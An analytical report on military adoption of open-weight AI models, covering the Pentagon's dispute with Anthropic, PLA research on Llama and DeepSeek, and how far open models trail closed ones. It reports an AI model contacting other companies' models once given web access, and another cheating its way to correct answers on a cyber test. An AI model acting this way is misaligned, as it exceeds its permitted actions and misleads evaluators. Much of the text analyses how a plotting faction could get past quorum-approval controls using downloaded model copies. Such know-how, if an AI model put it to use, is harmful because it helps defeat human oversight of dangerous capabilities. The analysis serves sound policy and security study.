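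The testers could examine how Beam behaves with web access. Help Net Security reports that when Reflection gave Beam this access, the model began to search for other companies' language models and send them queries. It advises customers to log this behaviour before they connect Beam to a network. Beam couldn't reach those services from an isolated military network, but on a connected one its queries could send secret text to an outside company.

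### Why an army wants the weights

Of the reasons to use open-weight models, the need to work without a connection is the hardest for closed services to meet. Ships, aircraft and forward units lose contact with distant data centres, and in a war an enemy will try to jam or cut their links. A model on the unit's own machine keeps working. Running the model locally also keeps secrets in. Meta points out that a government can run Llama without passing sensitive data through another company's systems.

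Meta also says that governments can fine-tune Llama on their own national security data and put specialized versions on devices in the field. Fine-tuning creates a second set of weights, which the public has never had. If Scale AI and its customers keep the weights of Defense Llama inside government systems, it is in effect a closed model built on an open-weight one. The government can then restrict access to it as Davidson and colleagues recommend for models without safeguards.

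A faction that downloads Llama 3 gets the public version and would have to find military data to train it on, so stealing a version already tuned for military use would serve it better. If a command puts tuned weights on hundreds of field devices, a thief could try to steal them from any of those devices. The command should probably guard the weights as closely as the secret records used to train them.

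The department's remaining motive is to escape vendors' terms. Edwards reports that it is building its systems so that no AI supplier can lock it in. The clearest reason is its dispute with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models were among the few that the military could use in classified settings. The company wanted its contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Department of Defense refused and insisted on using the software for "all lawful purposes", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and forbade defence contractors to do any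 business with it (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August the California court ruled against the designation made under a procurement statute that concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a second designation made under a broader statute, covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports a two-to-one vote. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

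In the Washington case, the Department of War told the court that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions two incidents from the evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use.

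Open weights would remove part of this risk, because the army would need neither the developer's consent nor its updates. But the model would still have whatever behavior the developer trained into it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. The same could be true of Llama, gpt-oss or Beam, though the army can at least retrain those models itself. To retrain a closed model, it would need the supplier's agreement.

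The department dealt with the problem mainly by switching to other closed suppliers. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He praised two of the replacements, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and said the mistake had been to rely on a single model. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that the military doesn't want to be bound by any one company's terms, but only modest evidence that it sees open weights as the way to avoid this.

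The new suppliers also set terms. OpenAI says its agreement rules out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. It also says that its engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will stay involved. These employees may matter more to a quorum rule than the written limits do, because they are outsiders whom a plotter would have to deceive or remove. A unit that runs downloaded weights with its own staff has no such outsiders unless its command brings them in.

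### Approved systems and unapproved copies

The military tightly controls open-weight models on its own networks. Before a tool goes live, testers examine it and an official accepts responsibility for the remaining security risk. Administrators decide who has an account, and the network can log what users do.

Security accreditation applies to a system before people start using it, whereas multi-party authorization requires several people to approve each dangerous command. A general could therefore have a fully accredited model draft orders without anyone else's agreement. Edwards and TechSpot mention no requirement for several people to approve a command in their accounts of the May agreements, and Vincent describes none in the systems that replaced Claude. Such rules may exist in secret, but the public record contains no working example from these networks.

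Official adoption also makes a faction's task somewhat easier. Nextgov shows a captain from the Pentagon's AI office teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents in July 2026. As such courses spread, a plotter has less need to risk exposure by recruiting an outside engineer. Whoever administers an approved server full of accelerators may also be able to run a second, ungated copy of a model on it. As a precaution, people outside the unit's chain of command could audit how it uses its processors.

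Poor official tools give people an innocent reason to use unapproved ones. An unnamed US official told Vincent that they pay for Claude and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no programming interface and doesn't let users build agents. However, Edwards reports hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so access may vary. The official did not say that any of the work at home was secret.

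This is the nearest thing to unsanctioned use in the coverage of these programmes, and it involves a closed service, not an open-weight model.

Habits like this could indirectly weaken a quorum rule. An honest officer with a good approved system has little reason to own a second machine, so one found in his office looks suspicious. If half his colleagues keep a private model because the official one is slow, a plotter's copy doesn't stand out. A command that wants to notice unapproved copies therefore has a reason to give its staff approved tools that work well.

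The news reports, company statements and court rulings on these programmes describe no case of a faction running an open-weight model against its own command, or of a soldier running an unapproved local copy on duty. But these sources deal with contracts, products and lawsuits, and a reporter covering those would come across a secret copy only by luck. Investigators can ask a closed model's provider for records, but with a local copy they would have to find the machine or someone willing to talk about it. A few cases could therefore easily have escaped notice.

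## Chinese military research on Llama and what it shows

A few days before Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used it to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. Llama's licence forbade this, but ChatBIT is weaker evidence for the bypass view than it seems, because the researchers were serving their own government and their model was less capable than some news reports suggested.

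### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how six researchers made the model. Three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two in separate units of the Academy of Military Science. The academy is the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

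The researchers studied open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and is unrelated to open-source software. They thought existing language models made up too many facts for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them.

Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, cites the ChatBIT paper when he describes a cheap way to do such training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a layer's original table of weights *W* as it is and trains two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. The layer then uses

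*W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If *B* has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, together they hold only 80,000. The researchers then adjust about 0.3 per cent as many numbers as they would by retraining the whole layer.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that another team had also built on Llama. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Scores normally run from 0 to 100.

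| Measure | What it matches against the reference answer | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of words, usually one to four words long | 2.39 points |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 points |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 2.26 points |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order | 1.59 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but word overlap is a poor test of that. If the reference answer is "The battalion has not crossed the river," the wrong answer "The battalion has crossed the river" matches six of its seven words, while the correct answer "Its troops remain on the near bank" matches only one. ChatBIT's small lead could therefore mean that it had learned the facts, or that it had learned to phrase its answers like the reference texts.

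Cheung also relays two examples from the researchers. When they asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT accurately described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of two measures planners use to evaluate weapons. ChatBIT showed some military knowledge in these examples, but the researchers chose them, and a good search engine could have helped with the first.

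Nobody outside the project has shown that the PLA put ChatBIT into service. In their Reuters report of 1 November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, Pomfret and Pang could not confirm the model's capabilities. The Chinese researchers wrote in their paper that they would later explore uses in strategic planning and command decisions.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. She had a reason to play the project down, and the comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning normally uses far less text than the original training. Vicuna, for example, was fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations. A dataset of that size can teach a model military vocabulary and a style of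 answering, but much of the model's ability comes from the base model.

### The figure of 90 per cent

Tom's Hardware reported that ChatBIT allegedly performed at around 90 per cent of GPT-4's level, but that figure refers to Vicuna. Pomfret and Pang had written that ChatBIT outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, and a hurried reader could easily take the figure as ChatBIT's.

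LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement by the team that built the model, claimed that it had more than 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, not GPT-4. GPT-4 was the judge that scored the answers. The team called the test "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous evaluation. A lead of two or three points over Vicuna in word overlap can't be converted into a percentage of GPT-4's ability.

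Accounts also differ on which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but say Meta released it in February 2023, which is when the first Llama came out. Another copy of their Reuters report, in Pakistan Today, has "Llama 13B". Cheung says the model is based on Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama and gives its training data as one trillion tokens, which fits the first version. Zhang and colleagues themselves write "LLaMA-13B", so the base was most likely the original Llama.

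### Simulated jamming and simulated forces

Two other studies that Cheung describes are closer to combat. In the first, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help a simulated aircraft jam enemy radar. Jamming means sending out signals that hide an aircraft or make false targets appear. The researchers divided the work between two kinds of program:

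1. Llama 2 chose the general settings for disrupting the radar.
2. Reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error, made quick adjustments as the enemy manoeuvred.
3. The simulation gave the agents a reward score for each attempt, and they learned to prefer actions that raised it.

With Llama 2 added, reward scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Cheung takes this to mean that the agents jammed successfully more often and wasted fewer actions.

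However, a reward score measures points that the programmer chooses to award, not a physical quantity, so a percentage rise depends on those choices. If an old strategy earns 100 points a flight and a new one earns 128, the score rises by 28 per cent. If the programmer also awarded 100 points for finishing the flight, the same strategies would earn 200 and 228, a rise of only 14 per cent, even though the aircraft behaved in exactly the same way. So the AVIC result doesn't mean that a real radar would lose its target 25 to 31 per cent more often.

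Chen's *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI* describes what appears to be the same or a closely related study, and reports that the system made better decisions than experienced human experts. iHLS's *Electronic Warfare Drones Enhanced with AI Power* adds that the system could change its attack up to ten times a second, but also relays experts' warnings about hardware limits and the model's size. A computer on an aircraft would have to run the system quickly enough, and a real radar operator might respond in ways the simulation's designers hadn't thought of.

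Later work of the same kind makes more careful claims. In *Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge and Large Language Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model plan the flight paths of an opposing drone in a simulated contest over radio signals. The opponent often earned higher rewards than it did when flying a fixed route, which makes a drone easy to beat. Yang and colleagues present the gain as a way to make tests inside the simulator harder.

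The second study in Cheung's account comes from an institute under NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker. Its researchers explored using Llama 2-70B to make PLA training more realistic by controlling computer-generated forces, the simulated soldiers and vehicles in a military exercise. At the higher level, the model would use the terrain and the enemy's position to choose an action that suited the mission. At the lower level, it would write varied scripts for how individual units behave. Cheung reports no score for this project, so it shows interest in the method but gives little evidence of how well it works.

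None of these results establishes what the PLA can do in the field. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), an analysis for the security company Recorded Future, warns that developers and sellers of such tools have a reason to exaggerate. But the PLA's capabilities could also exceed what the published work shows, since an army is unlikely to describe its best secret systems in a journal.

### Why Meta couldn't enforce its licence

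Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and other activities subject to US defence export controls. They also banned weapons development and content meant to incite violence. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

Meta could do little beyond saying that the use breached its license, and Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta first had to learn of the breach, which it could do here because the researchers had published their work. It then needed a way to stop the use, but as The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* points out, Meta has limited control over models running on servers in other countries. It would have had to bring any lawsuit against researchers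 at a Chinese military academy, probably in a Chinese court, over work that served the state.

Montgomery's statement doesn't seem to have deterred Geng Guotong of the Academy of Military Science, one of the six researchers who created ChatBIT. On 13 December 2024, six weeks after the Reuters report, he and colleagues applied for a patent on a method for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs for intelligence work. According to Haver, the application mentions Llama among the models the method could use, along with Chinese alternatives such as Alibaba's Qwen.

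Closed models appear in these patents too. Haver describes a June 2024 application by another unit of the academy that discusses fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface. The application doesn't prove that anyone did this, but if someone had, OpenAI would have had an account to investigate and close, which Meta did not have with Llama.

Whether Meta should have kept the weights private is a separate question. William Hannas of CSET told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists work so closely together. By early 2025, the PLA also had strong open-weight models from Chinese companies.

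### The PLA's move to DeepSeek and Qwen

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. In the PLA and defence-industry procurement records that Haver examined, DeepSeek first appears in February. By late May she had found more than 150 references to it, significantly more than to Qwen or to ChatGLM, a family of models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Some of these references came from the same documents, so the number of purchases was smaller.

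Other counts are lower but show the same preference. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders that year and Qwen in one. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools using DeepSeek's models, which it notes is a small number for a platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not authenticate every tender Jamestown had seen, according to IBTimes UK.

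The requests cover more sensitive work than ChatBIT did. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by two CSET researchers, give several examples:

- In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for attacks and defence, that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".
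- In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which US export controls cover, to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.
- In August 2025, a unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and comparing images.
- Other documents sought DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

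A procurement request shows what a unit wants to buy, but the supplier may deliver something worse or nothing at all. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm that sells AI hardware, won one of the largest contracts in Cheung and Lau's study. In February 2026 the PLA's procurement platform announced a one-year bidding ban on the firm for submitting falsified bidding materials, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

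The best evidence of delivery comes from a supplier, the Chinese data company TRS. Haver reports that TRS built a model for open-source intelligence on DeepSeek and that it names the PLA's National Defence University and National University of Defense Technology among the customers. ChatBIT was intended for much the same task, but the TRS model is a commercial product built on Chinese weights. TRS has an interest in advertising the sale, and Haver judges only that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence.

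Arms makers have also broadened their choice of models. *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, by Zou, Ding and colleagues, including co-authors at AVIC's Chengdu design institute, describes using GPT and DeepSeek to assign tasks to a simulated swarm. The researchers described the situation in a text prompt, so they could change models without retraining. In October 2024, a NORINCO academy applied for a patent on an intelligence model built on ChatGLM. Haver reports that the academy proposed to train it on reports from human sources and intercepted signals as well as public material.

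Chinese military writers have doubts about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an artillery and air defence academy who consider R1 too big for small autonomous platforms. They recommend V3 as more compact but warn that it sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is puzzling because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters, which is another reason to treat technical claims in PLA journals with care. Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent".

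Meta's Llama licence still has some relevance, because the "DeepSeek-70B" in the laboratory's request is probably the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by retraining a Llama model. But the licence had little effect on the PLA in 2024. Even perfect enforcement would now hinder the PLA little, because by 2025 it could meet most of its needs with models that Meta's terms had never covered.

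### State researchers and factions

The Chinese case shows that a licence doesn't stop a user who is willing to ignore it, but it isn't evidence that a faction has escaped its superiors' control in the same way. Zhang and colleagues put their names and employers on their paper and acknowledged a grant from Beijing's natural science fund. PLA units advertise for DeepSeek systems on an official platform. A faction plotting against its superiors would expose itself by doing either.

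ChatBIT's creators also had no authorization check to bypass, and there are no reports that a superior objected. They broke an American company's rules on behalf of their own command.

Some of the evidence does apply to a faction. LMSYS put the cost of training Vicuna-13B at around $300, and Zhang and colleagues found their training data on the internet. A faction with one capable engineer could probably have made something like ChatBIT in 2023 without access to military records. This gives some support to premise 3 of the bypass argument, that a faction can find the hardware and skill to run a model, but only for small models.

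Premise 4 requires the copy to be able to do work that the gate's designers meant to withhold, and ChatBIT provides little evidence of that. An officer might ask it what a US Army laboratory does, and no sensible quorum rule would require three signatures for that question. The AVIC system is more dangerous, but it needs an aircraft with jamming equipment, which a plotter would have to obtain from the armed forces. The system in the NORINCO patent depends on secret intelligence that a faction might not have.

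The spread of DeepSeek poses a more practical problem for any Chinese leader who wants to restrain his officers. Most of the PLA chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on the buyer's own premises. A quorum rule on one central service would not cover models on those machines, so the leadership would need to enforce the rule on each local server or on the networks and weapons the servers can reach. Cheung and Lau report that supporters of DeepSeek in the PLA have proposed multifactor authentication, which checks a user's identity in more than one way. This would help keep out impostors, but a general with a valid account could still act alone.

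ChatBIT is also a poor guide to what a faction could build now, because its base model dates from early 2023. Anyone who repeated the project with current open weights would start with a much more capable model and might not need to fine-tune it.

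## How far downloadable models trail closed ones

Closed models have also improved since ChatBIT's base model came out in 2023. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag between three and seven months. A quorum rule on a closed system can withhold an ability only until someone publishes weights that have it, so the lag limits how long the rule is useful for work that a downloaded model can do.

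### How researchers measure the lag

On a graph of test scores over time, one line shows the best score of any closed model available on each date, and a lower line shows the best score of any open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures both on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took three steps:

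1. They found the highest-scoring open-weight model available that day.
2. They looked back for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.
3. They counted the days since that date.

The average lag was four months. Because index scores are estimates, the researchers tested whether differences were significant by repeatedly drawing random samples from the benchmark results and recalculating the scores. They counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

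Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the difference. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, so it fails the strict test against that model. But Epoch's range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may well pass the looser test. A cautious designer of a quorum rule would plan around the four-month figure, because by then a downloadable model might already be as good as the closed one.

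The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score and the release of that open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. Release-day figures therefore make the lag look shorter than it usually is. A faction can use only what developers have already published, so Epoch's average over every day is a better guide to how far behind it would be.

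### Why the benchmark matters

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability has changed little. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The 2026 gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, so the apparent widening may be mostly noise.

The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on this test, nearly twice the overall lag. An average across subjects can hide a difference this large in the one subject a plotter cares about.

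Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch thinks this is plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Their true lag on unfamiliar work is therefore probably longer than public scores indicate. Cheating can also inflate scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Z.ai's model did this when the company Irregular tested its cyber abilities. Correct answers reached by cheating are poor evidence of what a model could do on a real network.

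Comparisons across years are harder still. A test hard enough for 2026 models gives all 2023 models low scores, and yaroslavvb (2026) warns in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the ranking of those low scorers is unreliable. The same lag can also have different practical consequences at different times. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. On Raschka's measure, R1 was only about five weeks further behind at release than Kimi K3, and the biggest change was that both open and closed models had become more capable.

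### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

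The range comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

In the other test, a model must carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro fell short of a weaker closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job.

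If downloadable models lag further behind closed ones on full attacks than on single steps, that would matter for authorization. A plotter who knows nothing about hacking needs a model that can finish the attack, while one with a skilled accomplice may only need help with single steps. But the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so even a completed run would not show that a model could break into an army's command network.

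AISI warns that its results don't support inferences about other capabilities. It also says the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Later evidence on that jump is mixed. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but CAISI had already judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

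GLM-5.3 came closer to the closed frontier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months after the company announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete attacks without help. Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it sells closed models, but Barry's independent measurement also puts the lag at well under a year.

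### The latest index scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes the most often quoted scores. It sometimes changes the tests in its Intelligence Index, so scores from different versions can't be compared. Raschka uses its separate Progress Index to compare models over time. Each row below compares models on one index at a single date.

| Index and date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
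|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1, 17 June 2026 (yaroslavvb) | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 points |
| Intelligence Index, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 points |
| Progress Index v1, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | 31 points |

The late-2026 scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its method after the June scores, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, so the apparent doubling of the gap in half a year may partly reflect the new method. The result also depends on the settings used. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting, and that one step down it ties with its closed rivals at 62.

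When closed models improve quickly, a downloadable model can trail by many points even if it is only a few months behind. In the June row, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model was already 9 points ahead.

All the open-weight leaders in the table are very large models. Tom's Hardware gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65, but gives only 20 each to two smaller open-weight models of a kind that people can often run on their own machines. The short lags therefore apply to a faction only if it has the hardware to run the largest models.

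### What a four-month lag does to a quorum rule

Suppose that in month 0 the imaginary army's closed AI service gains a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-run network without human help. The army puts the capability behind its three-of-five rule, and downloadable models trail closed ones by four months.

- *Months 0 to 4.* No open-weight model can do the same work. A plotter inside the army has to persuade three approvers, steal the weights or find another closed service that will help him.
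- *Month 4.* A developer publishes weights with the same capability. The gate still holds every request that reaches it, but the plotter can now use a copy.
- *After month 4.* The army's service has improved in the meantime. The gate withholds those improvements, each for about four months.

Epoch has put recent progress at the frontier at about 15 index points a year. Four months of progress is therefore

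15 × 4/12 = 5 points,

or roughly the difference between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The gap Epoch measured was larger, at 8 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from the looser test behind the four-month figure, since the strict test's six months would correspond to 7.5 points.

The example assumes that the army starts using the closed model on the day it comes out and that the plotter can run the open one at once. Let *L* be the lag, *d* the delay before the army adopts the closed model, and *u* the time the plotter needs to get a copy working, all in months. The gate then withholds the capability for

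*L* + *u* − *d*

months. With a lag of four months, an army that takes three months to adopt the model and a plotter who needs one month to set up his copy, the answer is two months. If the army takes five months, the answer is zero, and the copy is ready on the day the gate goes into service. This could easily happen, given that the Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT before it approved the service. A government that gets a model before the public does would have a negative *d*, and its gate would withhold the capability for longer.

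Progress could also become much faster. In the fast case that Davidson and colleagues consider, four months would bring as much progress as three years at the present rate, or 45 index points.

### Absolute thresholds and relative advantage

Whether a lag of a few months protects anyone depends on the task. Some tasks may be dangerous as soon as a downloaded model can do them. The model will still be able to do them next year, however far closed models have advanced, so the lag only delays the date when the quorum rule stops working for those tasks. For other tasks, the danger may depend on how the downloaded model compares with the government's newer systems. As those systems get better at defending against it, the old model becomes less dangerous, so a steady lead gives lasting protection.

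| Task | What success depends on | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to move two battalions into a capital | Roads, timetables and willing soldiers | Absolute threshold |
| Finding a legal pretext for emergency powers | The text of the law and a compliant court | Absolute threshold |
| Attacking a computer whose owner has not installed a fix | Whether the fix is in place | Absolute threshold |
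| Attacking a network that defenders check with a newer model | Who finds the flaw first | Relative advantage |
| Jamming a radar that changes its signals in response | Who adapts faster | Relative advantage |
| Spreading a false claim that the generals have joined a coup | Whether anyone credible can deny it in time | Some of each |

Cyber defence offers the best case for relative advantage. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can repair systems before attackers get similar tools. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic used its lead this way, giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Once those flaws are fixed, an attacker with an equally good open-weight model would have fewer left to exploit.

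Security fixes protect users only after they are installed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. During that interval, the defenders' better model doesn't protect users, so the task belongs under the absolute threshold.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its network in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An army that tests software for months before approving it is more like the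 hospital. Even with a newer model, it may lose to an attacker using an older one because its fixes arrive late.

Uren (2026) comes close to the absolute reading in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He takes the agencies to believe that nobody can restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users any longer, and he agrees.

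Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the threshold is so sharp. He had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview without much visible change, and that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing kinds of harm more than it created new ones. After a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October, he wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Many more things must go right before criminals cause serious harm, but an officer inside the network may already have completed several stages.

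The government's newer systems help against a faction only if loyal people control them and suspect a plot. The quorum rule is still useful because it can keep plotters away from the newest model and leave them with an older copy. But the army should not require the same three approvals for routine defensive work, because the people protecting the network would lose some of their lead while they wait.

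The index scores cannot show the capability threshold for a coup because the benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, programming and breaking into simulated networks, not the ability to seize power. A plotter also has to judge which commanders will join him, keep the plan secret and get people to obey. A four-month lag in programming is weak evidence of how much a downloaded copy would help with those tasks. AISI declined to generalize from cyber tasks to other capabilities, and generalizing to politics would be even less justified.

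### What could change the lag

Developers can lengthen the lag by withholding their strongest models. Epoch's index covers only models with enough public results, and Epoch notes that leading closed companies do not always release their best ones. Downloadable models therefore probably trail the best existing systems by more than four months. A government with access to an unreleased model could benefit from that extra lead, but so could the company's own executives, whom Davidson and colleagues count among the likely plotters. Chinese developers may also publish less. Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba withheld the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model.

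Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) has probably shortened the lag. According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe Chinese developers owe much of their progress to it, though several of the developers deny this. The method requires access to the stronger model's answers, and closed developers have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning and block users who collect outputs in bulk. A model that runs only on a classified network would give outsiders no answers to copy, so its particular abilities might spread more slowly than those of a public chatbot.

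Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results on the browser flaws. It might transfer hacking skills poorly because closed services refuse many hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to train on. If so, open-weight models could lag further in dangerous fields than in general ability.

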